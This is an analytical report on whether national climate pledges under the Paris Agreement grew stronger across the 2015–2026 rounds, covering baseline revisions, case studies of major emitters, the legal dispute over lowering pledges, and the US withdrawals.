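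The government that changes the baseline is best placed to do this calculation, because it has both inventories and knows what it assumed, so it is reasonable to expect every revised pledge to restate the old target in the new accounts. Política por Inteiro and the Talanoa Institute had argued since 2020 for a simpler solution, a limit in tonnes, and Brazil adopted one in 2023. Política por Inteiro's *Brazil sets absolute emissions targets in revised NDC* (2023) describes this limit as a "corrector". If a new inventory changes the 2005 figure, the limit stays the same and the percentage reduction changes instead.

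This arithmetic would not have shown that Mexico dropped its peak year or that Brazil dropped its forest measures. To find such omissions, someone has to check each item in the old pledge against the new one. Under the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, a party that has included a source of emissions in its pledge should continue to include it, but no equivalent rule covers policies or intermediate dates.

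### Brazil's 2035 pledge under the same tests

In November 2024 Brazil promised to cut emissions by 59% to 67% from the 2005 level by 2035, to between 1.05 and 0.85 billion tonnes. According to the Talanoa Institute (2024), only the weaker end of this range counts as the starting point for judging later progression. That end is 150 million tonnes below the 2030 limit Brazil announced in 2015, and the stronger end is 350 million below it. The 2015 plan lowered the limit by 100 million tonnes between 2025 and 2030, so the new pledge also steepens the decline somewhat.

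Brazil's targets look weaker when forests are excluded. They limit net emissions, so carbon absorbed by growing forests offsets emissions from elsewhere. Climate Action Tracker used to estimate that the 2030 target allowed 890 million tonnes from everything except land use and forests. It now estimates 1,275 million, because the national climate plan has the land sector absorbing a net 75 million tonnes in 2030. The range for 2035 is 1,134 to 1,328 million, so at the weaker end, emissions outside the land sector could be higher than in 2030.

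Brazil's net limit for 2030 is still 1.2 billion tonnes, and saving forests is a real way to cut emissions, so Brazil has not weakened its pledge by planning to rely more on them. But forests can burn, and a later government can allow people to clear them. A net limit lets a country shift from cutting fossil fuels to relying on forests, and a reviewer would notice the shift only by asking for separate fossil fuel and forest figures.

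The 2035 pledge is also mainly a percentage again. Climate Action Tracker classifies it as a cut from a base year with indicative tonnages, whereas in the 2023 pledge the tonnages were the main target and the percentages were indicative. If the next inventory raises the 2005 emissions figure by 10%, a 59% cut will allow about 1.15 billion tonnes instead of 1.05 billion, and a future government could again say that it had changed nothing. Brazil could prevent this by stating that the tonnages take precedence over the percentage.

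## Whether national climate targets tightened from 2015 to 2025

Unlike Brazil and Mexico, most large emitters that filed new pledges around 2020 promised deeper cuts for 2030, and the world's combined pledges became clearly stronger. In the next round, between 2024 and 2026, governments set targets for 2035, and by most measures the combined pledges hardly improved. The later round is the better test of the progression norm because it was the first in which every party had to file a successive pledge.

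### The record, round by round

The first pledges had no predecessors, so they serve only as a baseline for judging later ones. Nearly every country filed one; the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, counts 194 parties that had done so before the latest round. It estimates that under the first pledges for 2030, carbon dioxide emissions from energy would have grown by 0.6% a year, about half the average rate since 2010.

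For the second round of pledges, *Updated nationally determined contributions collectively raise ambition levels but need strengthening further* (den Elzen, Dafnomilis and colleagues, 2022) compares projected world emissions in 2030 if every government carried out its latest pledge with projected emissions under the pledges in force in October 2020. By January 2022, 156 countries with 84% of world emissions had filed new or updated pledges, which lowered projected 2030 emissions by 3.8 billion tonnes.

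Nine members of the G20, a group of the largest economies, accounted for 3.3 billion tonnes of gross reductions. Some of their changes are easy to verify because the baseline stayed the same. Japan raised its target from a 26% cut below 2013 levels to a 46% cut, and Canada raised its target from 30% below 2005 levels to between 40% and 45%. Argentina lowered its cap on 2030 emissions from 483 million tonnes, or 369 million with foreign support, to an unconditional 349 million.

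Two G20 members' new pledges instead raised emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes. These were apparently Brazil and Mexico, the only two for which den Elzen and colleagues noted a raised baseline. Australia and Indonesia resubmitted the same percentage targets, while India and Türkiye had not yet filed an update. The G20 changes amount to a net reduction of 3 billion tonnes, which leaves roughly 0.8 billion of the total reduction to all other countries. According to den Elzen and colleagues, the total reduction had to be about three times as large to keep warming well below 2°C, and seven times as large to keep it to 1.5°C.

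By the end of August 2026, 154 parties accounting for 71% of world emissions had filed third-round pledges. A draft text from the Antalya conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put the number at 167 by 18 November. PBL projects that the new pledges would reduce world emissions in 2035 to about 2.5 billion tonnes below the level expected from the 2030 pledges.

That looks like progression, but like Brazil's claim in 2020, it compares two different years. The pledged pace of cuts is a better guide, and the IEA finds that it has slowed. The updated pledges of the Glasgow period implied that energy emissions would fall by about 1% a year until 2030. The new pledges imply growth of 0.4% a year to 2035, or a fall of 0.3% a year if countries also meet their conditional targets. Some of the slowdown arises because the IEA dropped US pledges from its total after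 the United States withdrew.

Projections of warming show little improvement either. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the Paris goals each year, and its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". Its projection fell in one year from between 2.6°C and 2.8°C to between 2.3°C and 2.5°C, but changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement and the American withdrawal was about to cancel another 0.1°C. The 2026 edition put the figure back at 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author, attributed the change to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This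 Century*.

| Round | Parties that filed | Share of world emissions | Stronger or weaker | Projected emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pledges, 2015–2016 | nearly all | nearly all | nothing to compare | energy emissions grow 0.6% a year |
| Updates, 2020–2022 | 156 by January 2022 | 84% | in the G20, nine stronger and two weaker | 3.8 billion tonnes less in 2030 than under the old pledges |
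| Pledges for 2035, 2024–2026 | 154 by August 2026 | 71% | about 15 parties changed their 2030 targets | 2.5 billion tonnes less in 2035 than in 2030 |

The third row has no count of stronger and weaker 2035 targets because few countries had an earlier target for that year. Changes to 2030 targets can be counted. Governments could have strengthened those targets when they filed new ones for 2035, but PBL found that only around 15 of the 104 parties that had filed 2035 targets by March 2026 (counting the European Union as one) changed their 2030 targets at all. Those parties together produce about 1% of world emissions.

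Some evidence suggests that targets did tighten. Dafnomilis, Hooijschuur and colleagues find in *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* that 15 of 24 countries with unconditional 2030 targets are likely to meet them under current policies, but only six countries are likely to meet their 2035 targets. More governments therefore seem to need new policies to meet their 2035 targets. But part of the difference arises because the projections exclude future laws, and governments have more time to pass such laws before 2035 than before 2030.

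The pledges have also become broader. Among the first 64 parties to file, the share with economy-wide targets rose from 81% to 89%, according to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). The secretariat warned against drawing global conclusions from so few pledges.

### Why the published figures differ

In November 2025 the UN climate secretariat projected that the pledges would cut world emissions to 12% below 2019 levels by 2035. Its October 2026 estimate was 6%. The Straits Times gives two reasons for the drop other than governments weakening their pledges: the United States was no longer counted in the total, and in 2025 the secretariat had to model the many pledges that were still missing.

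The American withdrawal affects other statistics too. UNDP counted 128 parties with 78% of world emissions at the end of December 2025, a larger share than the 154 parties had eight months later. The withdrawal took effect in between and probably explains most of the drop, although the two UN bodies may also measure emissions differently. In UNEP's 2026 report, the gap between pledges and current policies appears to have narrowed. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) attributes this largely to UNEP replacing the American pledge with American policies. Because the United States wasn't meeting its pledge, this change made the gap smaller.

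Counts of countries are easier to reconcile because they differ mainly in how they treat the European Union's joint pledge. PBL's count of 104 parties in March 2026 rises to 131 when the 27 member states are added, which matches the IEA's "more than 130 countries". For the same reason, Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports 127 new pledges for the 154 parties.

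UNEP and the secretariat nearly agree on emissions in 2035, but their percentages differ because they measure from different years. UNEP's 2026 report projects a cut of 11% to 15% from 2025 levels, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), while the secretariat projects 6% to 9% from 2019 levels. The secretariat's earlier table implies emissions of about 55.6 billion tonnes in 2019, so its projected cut would leave between 50.6 and 52.2 billion. That is 11% to 13% below UNEP's figure of 58.4 billion for 2025. As with Brazil's percentages, a higher baseline makes the same level of emissions look like a deeper cut. UNEP had a good reason to change its baseline, though, since it was also recalculating how fast emissions must fall from now on.

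Land use makes a similar difference. The November update of UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) projects world emissions in 2035 of 48.9 billion tonnes with land use, 12% below 2019, and 49.4 billion without it, only 7% below. These figures imply that clearing forests and other land use added roughly 2.5 billion tonnes in 2019, and that land is projected to absorb half a billion tonnes in 2035. Nearly half of the 12% cut thus depends on forests and soils, where measurements are poorer than for power stations and one bad fire season can undo several years of progress.

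Conditional targets widen the range further. For the 113 parties in the same update, emissions in 2035, excluding land use, would be 10% below 2019 levels if they met only their unconditional targets and 14% below if they also met their conditional ones. By 2024, 111 of 195 parties had filed conditional pledges, according to Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10*. A government can raise its conditional target and leave the unconditional one unchanged, and whether that counts as tightening depends on which target the analyst uses. For countries with only a conditional target, Den Elzen and colleagues assumed that emissions without support would be those expected under current policies.

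### Targets that existing policy already meets

Some governments pledge less than their own policies are likely to deliver. If a country's pledge allows 100 million tonnes of emissions in 2035 but its policies would reduce them to 90 million, most analysts count 90 million in the world total. Climate Action Tracker and PBL both do this because they want to estimate what the world will emit, and a government is unlikely to abandon its policies just because its pledge allows higher emissions.

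PBL projects that world emissions will be 51 to 51.5 billion tonnes in 2035 if countries carry out their unconditional pledges, which is 8% to 9% below 2019. In this projection, PBL credits some countries with reductions that their pledges don't require. If it counted every pledge as written, the total would be 6.0 to 6.8 billion tonnes higher, putting it 2% to 4% above the 2019 level and above the projection for current policies.

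This is sensible for forecasting temperature, but it makes progression hard to test. If the country in the example loosened its pledge from 100 million tonnes to 110 million, or tightened it from 110 million to 100 million, the world total would stay the same because the analyst would still enter 90 million. PBL's assessment puts China, India and Russia in this position. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether such countries have weakened or strengthened their pledges, so they have to read the pledges themselves.

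China's 2021 update shows that a country can raise its stated targets substantially while committing to little extra action. The last column gives den Elzen and colleagues' projections for 2030 under the policies China already had.

| | First pledge for 2030 | 2021 update | Existing policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in carbon dioxide emissions | around 2030 | before 2030 | before 2030 |
| Cut in emissions per unit of GDP since 2005 | 60–65% | over 65% | at least 65% |
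| Share of energy from non-fossil sources | about 20% | about 25% | at least 25% |
| Growth in forest stock (cubic metres) | about 4.5 billion | about 6 billion | 6 billion |
| Wind and solar capacity | no target | 1,200 gigawatts | 800 gigawatts |

Every target in China's pledge became stronger, so any comparison of the two texts would show progress. But existing policies were already projected to meet the new targets for emissions per unit of GDP, the emissions peak, the energy share and forests, so they required nothing beyond what China was already expected to do. The target for emissions per unit of GDP seems much tighter when compared only with the earlier pledge. If the Chinese economy were four times its 2005 size by 2030, a 60% cut would allow emissions of 1.6 times the 2005 level, and a 65% cut would allow 1.4 times, which is an eighth less.

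Only the wind and solar target, which had no equivalent in the first pledge, went further. Den Elzen and colleagues estimated that building 1,200 gigawatts instead of 800 would lower emissions in 2030 by about 0.8 billion tonnes, compared with 3.3 billion for all nine stronger G20 pledges together.

Comparing pledges with existing policy also has a weakness, because the result depends on which came first. A government that passes laws and then writes its pledge appears to promise nothing new, while one that announces a high target with no laws behind it appears very ambitious. Lawyers who treat highest possible ambition as a legal standard would trust the first government more. A pledge that matches policy may simply be credible, but one that falls short of policy is harder to defend. PBL finds that China's 2035 pledge falls short of its existing policies.

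That pledge is also measured from an unusual baseline, a peak whose level China has not specified, so PBL considers the emissions it allows highly uncertain. For example, a 10% cut from a peak of 14 billion tonnes would allow emissions of 12.6 billion, while the same cut from 15 billion would allow 13.5 billion. A higher peak therefore loosens the target. Unlike a target per unit of GDP, a target set against a peak at least requires emissions to fall. But PBL finds that China, like India, will have to cut considerably faster after 2035 to reach net zero on time.

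### India, the European Union and Nigeria

In the two main parts of its first pledge, India promised to lower emissions per unit of GDP by 33% to 35% from 2005 levels by 2030 and, if it received foreign support, to have non-fossil sources make up about 40% of its electricity capacity. To convert these targets into tonnes, Den Elzen and colleagues had to use an energy model and assume that the emissions target excluded farming and land use. They estimated emissions of 4.3 to 4.5 billion tonnes in 2030, with the capacity target lowering that by another 0.3 billion.

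India was slow to file in both later rounds. It had not updated its pledge by January 2022, and UNDP listed India and Argentina as the only two G20 members without a new pledge at the end of 2025, more than ten months after the deadline. India had filed by the end of March 2026. PBL projects that its policies will bring emissions below what the new pledge allows.

PBL also found that India's pledge is in line with 1.5°C under one way of dividing the global effort, which gives every person an equal share of emissions over time. This leaves more room for countries with low past emissions. China's and Türkiye's pledges are also in line with 1.5°C under this method. India can therefore argue that its pledge is fair, but a critic can reply that a country expecting to do better than its pledge has not pledged its highest possible ambition. Officials may have kept the pledge low because they were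 unsure how fast the economy would grow. That would fit the view that one-way rules make governments cautious, but ordinary caution about a forecast would lead to the same pledge without such rules.

The European Union's record is the clearest of the four. In 2015 it pledged to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. It later raised this to at least 55%, and has now promised a cut of between 66% and 73% by 2035. The first increase is slightly smaller than it looks, because the 55% target subtracts carbon absorbed by forests from emissions and the headline 40% target did not. The earlier pledge also included the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU and set its own target of 68%.

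The two ends of the range for 2035 match, and may come from, straight lines between the EU's other targets. A line from 55% in 2030 to net zero in 2050 passes through 66% in 2035, and a line from 55% to the EU's 2040 target of 90% passes through 72.5%. The low end of the new pledge therefore continues the path to net zero that the EU had already set, and only the high end keeps pace with the 2040 target.

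According to PBL, the EU's pledge, like China's, requires little beyond current policy. But the EU put its 2030 target into law and, in July 2021, proposed a large package of measures to meet it. PBL also finds that the EU's 2035 pledge is one of only two, with the United Kingdom's, that fall within the cheapest global pathways for 1.5°C. The size of the gap between pledge and policy is therefore a poor measure of ambition by itself. It may be small because the target is easy or because the government has already passed the laws needed to meet it.

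Nigeria emits far less than any of these three, and its pledge progressed mainly in the type of target. It used to promise a cut from forecast emissions, but it now promises to cut emissions by 32.2% from 2018 levels by 2035. The IEA singles out this pledge as an example among developing economies. If a hypothetical country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2018 and forecasts 160 million for 2035, a 20% cut from the forecast allows 128 million, which is 28% more than in 2018. A later government could also raise the limit by raising the forecast, as Mexico did. A 32.2% cut from 2018 levels allows about 68 million regardless of the forecast.

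Few poorer countries have gone this far. The IEA calculates that energy emissions in developing economies as a group would grow by 2.6% a year under the new pledges, compared with 2.7% under the previous ones. In mid-2025, some of the smallest emitters still relied on pledges from 2016, which Kustova and colleagues attribute to a lack of administrative capacity. Yet the roughly 15 parties that changed their 2030 targets must also be small emitters, since they produce on average less than 0.1% of world emissions each, so few if any large emitters can have changed theirs.

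### What raised the pledges

In November 2025, the secretariat said that emissions had been on course before Paris to rise by 20% to 48% by 2035, whereas the pledges now point to a 12% fall. The higher figures come from three scenarios with little or no climate policy, chosen from the upper end of the range. The difference between them and the pledges therefore includes the effects of everything that has happened since, including cheaper solar panels, wars and elections. The draft text for Antalya similarly cited a drop in expected warming, from more than 4°C "according to some projections" to about 2.6°C, as evidence that the Paris Agreement is working. Even if both comparisons are fair, they cannot isolate the effect of one clause of the agreement.

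It is hard to think of a comparison that could isolate the effect of Article 4.3, because all parties are subject to it, leaving no group of similar countries without it. The article applied equally in the 2021 and 2025 rounds, so it cannot by itself explain why the 2021 round took 3.8 billion tonnes off projected emissions while the 2025 round left the outlook for warming about the same. It might still have been necessary for both results, for instance by stopping governments from filing weaker pledges when conditions were bad.

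Cheaper clean energy probably made the second round easier, but like the previous explanation, it doesn't account for the third. Den Elzen and colleagues found that the updated pledges had limited economic effects in major economies. Solar and wind power then kept growing faster than forecast, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If pledges followed costs, the third round should have been stronger than the second. Instead, China and India expect to emit less than their pledges allow. Cheaper technology seems to have changed what these countries do more than what they promise, which is close to the opposite of what the norm was meant to achieve.

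Summits clearly affect when governments file. Many of the second-round updates came shortly before the Glasgow conference of 2021, and the United States presented its pledge at a summit it hosted that April. In November 2025, 53 parties filed as the conference in Brazil approached, according to UNDP, although more than 50 others expected to file there delayed until 2026. It is less clear whether summits also lead governments to set tighter targets. The conference in Brazil produced many filings but very little tightening. The effect of diplomacy also can't be fully separated from that of the treaty, because the five-year deadline in Article 4.9 gives hosts and campaigners a date to organise around. The deadline would have this effect even without the progression clause.

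Kustova and colleagues look at peer pressure more directly, drawing on earlier research, 108 daily reports from climate conferences between 2015 and 2024, government statements, and interviews with seven experts. They credit peer and social pressure with "some gains in ambition", citing a 2023 study by Jernnäs, but say the same pressure led other governments to file inflated or overly conservative pledges. One interviewee thought campaigners and conference hosts had applied only limited pressure in the latest round. This kind of evidence can show that pressure was present and that informed people think it mattered, but not how much weaker the pledges would have been without it, and it can't separate pressure to progress from pressure simply to file.

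A narrower approach is to look in the pledges for evidence that the Paris process influenced them. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, used a language model to compare 75 new pledges with fourteen paragraphs of the 2023 stocktake, and distinguished pledges that cite the stocktake from those that only cover the same themes. The distinction matters because a country may expand solar power because it is cheap and happen to match the stocktake's recommendations. A citation is better evidence of influence, but a ministry can add one after the government has set its target. The wider coverage of the new pledges may be more convincing evidence. The stocktake decision encouraged governments to set targets for the whole economy, and cheap solar panels give a government no particular reason to include farming or waste in its pledge. Even so, some governments may have widened their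 coverage simply because they had become better at measuring emissions.

Domestic politics seems to best explain the largest changes. Kustova and colleagues describe pledges as highly vulnerable to domestic political shifts, and name Australia, Brazil, South Korea and the United States. The 2020 round offers a small test, because only states with a 2025 target had to file a new pledge. If the duty to progress were the main cause of tighter targets, those states should have tightened more reliably than the rest. Of the two largest, the United States moved from a 26% to 28% cut by 2025 to a 50% to 52% cut by 2030, while Brazil weakened its pledge. Both had the same treaty obligation and access to the same cheaper technology, but they had very different governments.

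## Lowered targets, changes of government and withdrawal

A government that dislikes its predecessor's climate pledge can ignore it, replace it with a weaker one or leave the treaty. Donald Trump's advisers argued over these options in the spring of 2017, and much of the argument was about Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement. That article lets a party change its current pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", and it does not mention lowering a pledge. The progression clause, Article 4.3, applies to the step from one pledge to the next.

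### The dispute over Article 4.11

President Obama pledged to cut American emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. By May 2017 the Trump administration was rejecting four of the pledge's five main components in whole or in part, according to Take Care's *What Happens if the U.S. Remains in the Paris Agreement* (2017). If the United States stayed in the agreement, it would probably have to lower the target or miss it.

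Chemnick (2017), in *Can the U.S. weaken its target?*, reported that a White House meeting broke down over whether Article 4.11 allowed a lower target. Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, wanted to stay in the Paris Agreement, and their case depended on the article allowing one. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, wanted to leave and read the article as a ban on backsliding. Christopher Horner of a free-market think tank agreed with Pruitt. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Should President Trump Keep His Promise to Cancel the Paris Agreement* quotes him as insisting that "Article 4 does not permit revisions downward". These opponents of the pledge defended the strictest reading of the norm because it made withdrawal look like the only way to get rid of Obama's target.

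The officials who had negotiated the agreement for Obama took the opposite view. C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a brief to which Biniaz and Bodansky contributed, argued that Article 4.11 encourages parties to raise their pledges without forbidding them to lower them. Article 4.2 requires parties to "maintain" pledges, but on this reading a party only has to have a pledge in place at all times and may replace it with another. Negotiators had discussed a ban on lowering pledges and rejected it. Some feared that governments would offer less at the start if they could never lower their pledges. Todd Stern, who had led the American team, told Chemnick that a ban would have been "a good prescription for countries to lowball" their targets. Some negotiators thought the agreement would last longer if a government in difficulty could adjust its pledge instead of leaving.

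Lawyers who wanted to protect the norm disagreed. DIPublico's *The US and the Paris Agreement* argued that "maintain" also covers the level of ambition, so a party must try to keep to its chosen level until the next cycle. An early negotiating text had listed grounds for lowering a pledge, including extreme natural events and a lack of foreign support, but nobody had proposed a change in domestic politics as one of them. Governments could not agree on the list and dropped it. The essay concedes that one can read the omission as permission to lower a pledge or as disapproval of doing so.

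Church (2017), a lawyer at the campaign group ClientEarth, took a position in between in *Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge?* He thought the words "with a view to" make a country's intention matter. He compared the clause to a football rule that players must kick the ball with a view to scoring, which would let a player pass back to the goalkeeper to build an attack but not shoot into his own net. On this reading, a developing country could temporarily slow its emissions cuts to keep its programme from failing, but lowering a target to create coal jobs would be a breach. Trump's stated reasons would have failed this test, though a less candid government could describe almost any lowered target as a temporary step towards a stronger one.

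The negotiating history supports Stern and Biniaz's permissive reading, although they were recalling a position their own delegation had fought for, at a time when they wanted the United States to stay. Their critics can point to the structure of Article 4. Article 4.3 compares each new pledge with the "then current" one. If a state lowered a 30% pledge to 20% a year before the next deadline and then filed 25%, the new pledge would count as progression even though it was weaker than what the state had promised at the start of the cycle. Unrestricted lowering between deadlines would therefore leave Article 4.3 with very little effect. The International Court of Justice's later holding that pledges must become more demanding over time also counts against the permissive reading, but that holding concerned successive pledges, not the lowering of an existing one.

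### How a state leaves the Paris Agreement

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a party can withdraw by giving written notice to the UN Secretary-General once the agreement has been in force for that party for three years. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice arrives, or later if the notice says so. The party doesn't have to give a reason or get anyone's consent. A party that leaves the 1992 climate convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement as well.

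The agreement took effect for the United States on 4 November 2016, so the country could not withdraw by this route before 4 November 2020. Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017. In a letter that August, reproduced in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2017), Ambassador Nikki Haley wrote that her government would give notice as soon as it was eligible, unless it found "suitable terms for reengagement". The United Nations (2019) confirmed that the United States gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day allowed.

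The United States could have left the Paris Agreement sooner by withdrawing from its parent convention. It had belonged to the convention since the 1990s, so the three-year wait before it could give notice had long passed. Notice in June 2017 would have ended its membership of both treaties a year later. Trump did not use this route in his first term.

| American step | UN received the document | Took or takes effect |
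|---|---|---|
| Joined the Paris Agreement | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Left it | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Rejoined it | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Left it again | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Leaves the climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost, because the waiting periods for withdrawal had taken up nearly all of his term. Joe Biden sent a new acceptance on his first day in office. UNFCCC's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* gives the date of return as 19 February 2021, 107 days after the exit.

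The Paris Agreement's waiting periods for withdrawal gave much less protection in Trump's second term. A country must wait three years after joining before it can give notice, but the United States had rejoined in 2021, so Trump could give notice in his first week back in office. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) dates the notice to 27 January 2025 and the exit to a year later, with almost three years of his term left.

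Trump also ordered withdrawal from the convention in January 2026. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the formal notice to 27 February 2026, so the country remains a party until 27 February 2027. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* notes that the government had already stopped behaving like a party in 2025, when it skipped key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory emissions report.

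Leaving the convention makes a return slower, because only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement. If a new president sent an acceptance of the convention on 20 January 2029, the United States would become a party to it 90 days later, on 20 April. Joining the Paris Agreement would take another 30 days, so the country could be back by late May, in time for the pledges due in 2030. A Just Security article argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a president could rejoin the convention without a new vote. Both writers had defended that position before, and no court has tested it.

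### What became of the American pledges

The Biden administration pledged to cut US emissions 50% to 52% from 2005 levels by 2030. In December 2024 it filed a second pledge, for a cut of 61% to 66% by 2035. Trump did not replace either pledge with a weaker one, and both remained formally in place during 2025. The US duty to maintain a pledge ended when the country left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. The UN climate secretariat and the IEA have since dropped the American pledges from their totals. Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that the country is no longer trying to reduce its emissions.

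In Trump's first term, the United States remained a party to the Paris Agreement for longer, more than three years, after publicly refusing to pursue its target. In a speech on 1 June 2017, published by the White House, Trump announced that the country would cease all implementation of the agreement "as of today", including its pledge. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 4.2 to pursue domestic measures, but no body under the agreement had the power to rule on it.

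The timing also meant that, by leaving, Trump never had to write a pledge of his own. Obama's 2025 target made a new American pledge due by 2020, and the first exit took effect eight weeks before that year ended. When Trump returned to office in 2025, Biden had already filed the next pledge. A weaker American pledge, with an explanation of how it represented a progression, would have directly tested the norm.

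A state that leaves the Paris Agreement and later rejoins may have no "then current" pledge for Article 4.3 to apply to. Read literally, the article would let it start again with a lower target. The issue did not arise in 2021, because Biden's target was clearly stronger than Obama's. It could arise in 2029 if a president wanted to rejoin but thought the 2035 target was out of reach after years without federal climate policy. Other governments would probably accept a lower target to get the United States back, although a state that left in order to lower its target would be exploiting the same gap.

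### Canada left a treaty, and Japan lowered a pledge

Canada withdrew from a much stricter commitment under the Kyoto Protocol, a binding limit on emissions averaging 6% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. A Liberal government had ratified the treaty, and Stephen Harper's Conservative government inherited the target when emissions were far above it. Harper's government gave notice in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended.

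By then, Canada could have complied only by buying large quantities of emission credits from other countries, which its environment minister estimated would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. A country that missed its limit was supposed to lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne it emitted above the limit. Kyoto had no provision for lowering a target mid-period. Withdrawing freed Canada from both the purchase and the penalty.

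In 2009 Japan voluntarily pledged to cut its emissions to 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 if other major economies also acted. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, it shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead. In 2013 a new government replaced the pledge with a target of 3.8% below 2005 levels, which is about 3% above 1990 levels. Chemnick reports that the change drew some criticism and that Japan stayed in the process. Japan later made two pledges for 2030, the second much stronger than the first.

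Canada, which had no way to lower its target, left, while Japan, which could lower its target, stayed and later did more. This fits the argument of the negotiators in Paris who opposed a ban on lowering targets, but the two countries also differed in other ways. Japan had lost a large source of low-carbon electricity, whereas Canada's government had never much wanted its target. Japan might have been forgiven under a strict treaty too, and Harper might have abandoned a voluntary pledge just as readily.

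### Whether strict norms push states to leave

Trump's 2017 speech contains the most direct evidence that a norm of rising ambition can push a state to withdraw from an agreement. He warned that such agreements "only tend to become more and more ambitious over time" and that staying would expose the country to "massive legal liability". About 40 conservative groups had already written to him that staying exposed his plans for deregulation to "unnecessary legal risk", according to News Sniffer's *Trump Administration Delays Decision on Leaving Climate Pact*.

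The risk seems to have been small. C2ES expected American courts to hold that the agreement created no domestically enforceable rights and, in any case, did not require a state to achieve its pledge. According to Take Care, the worst consequence of a weaker pledge would be a meeting with the non-punitive compliance committee. A commentary in Lawfare accepted that the agreement should not prevent the repeal of Obama's power-plant rules, but held that the administration had to consider whether judges might try to use it to block the repeal. A government can act on such a fear even when most lawyers consider it unfounded.

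The fear was probably not the deciding reason for the withdrawal. Most of the speech was about lost jobs, coal, payments to the UN's Green Climate Fund and the supposed advantage to China and India. Trump had promised during his campaign to leave, and in the same speech he called the agreement "non-binding". He left a second time after the treaty's American negotiators had publicly explained that he could file a lower target instead.

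Trump's withdrawal from the convention is stronger evidence against the claim. The convention has no progression clause, and Just Security notes that its original emissions aim for rich countries was non-binding because the United States insisted on it. If strictness were the main reason for leaving, we would expect Trump to have stayed in the convention, as he did in his first term.

The claim holds up better in a narrower form, in which a strict norm gives people who already want to leave a useful argument and weakens the case of those who would accept a lower pledge as a compromise. Tillerson and Kushner's case depended on Article 4.11 allowing a lower pledge. In an administration more evenly divided than Trump's, a clear ban on lowering pledges could have decided the matter in favour of leaving. Canada also fits, since a binding limit that would have been expensive to meet made withdrawal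 attractive to a government that might otherwise have simply missed its target.

### Whether easy exit keeps the others in

No other state had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by 12 November 2026, and none had asked to leave the convention. André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 climate conference, told reporters this in Antalya (Meia Hora, *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*, 2026). In June, China's environment minister had told governments that the process would not "stop, or even slow down" because individual countries were absent (AsiaOne, *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says*, 2026).

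Some governments wavered in their commitment to the Paris Agreement. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, recalled his negotiators from the November 2024 conference, and early in 2025 Indonesia's climate envoy asked why his country should comply if the United States would not. Before taking office in 2019, Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro had talked of leaving the agreement. He stayed in but weakened Brazil's pledge, and the next government restored it by filing a new document.

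Brazil is probably the best evidence for leaving governments some room to weaken their pledges. It had weaker targets for about three years, but it stayed in the Paris Agreement and kept reporting its emissions, and the next government did not have to rejoin. This is only one case, though, and Bolsonaro may have stayed for other reasons, such as trade with Europe.

The absence of other exits is weaker evidence on whether easy exit helps. States may join more readily when they know they can leave, but nobody can observe how many would have refused a treaty without Article 28. Membership also demands little. Legal Planet's *The US’s Departure from the Paris Climate Agreement* (2019) argued that Trump could have stayed in and made little effort to stay on track for the 2015 target. A government that can do that without penalty has little reason to accept the diplomatic damage of leaving, however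 easy the procedure is.

Governments can also follow the United States without leaving, by filing late, pledging only what they already expect to achieve, or blocking stronger decisions. Many did at least one of these in the latest round. How far the American exit contributed is unclear, since several of them had behaved this way before. DIPublico warned in 2017 that if other parties accepted a weaker American pledge as lawful, it would be impossible to press countries like India to keep theirs. The other parties never had to decide whether to accept a weaker pledge, because the United States never filed one. An exit may damage the norm less than an accepted breach, since the remaining parties can still treat the norm as valid among themselves.

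Resources' *If the Endangerment Finding Structurally Hampers US Climate Policy* argues that the Paris structure can in principle survive countries abandoning or lowering their pledges, but that the pledges of large economies matter most. When a large economy abandons or lowers its pledge, it does more damage to the combined total than a small one does.

### What domestic law can protect

A president can withdraw without Senate approval from a treaty that an earlier president joined without it. Obama's team had designed the Paris Agreement to avoid a Senate vote, and Trump didn't need one to withdraw. Much of Obama's pledge also depended on regulations that the next administration could withdraw. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders even faster, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

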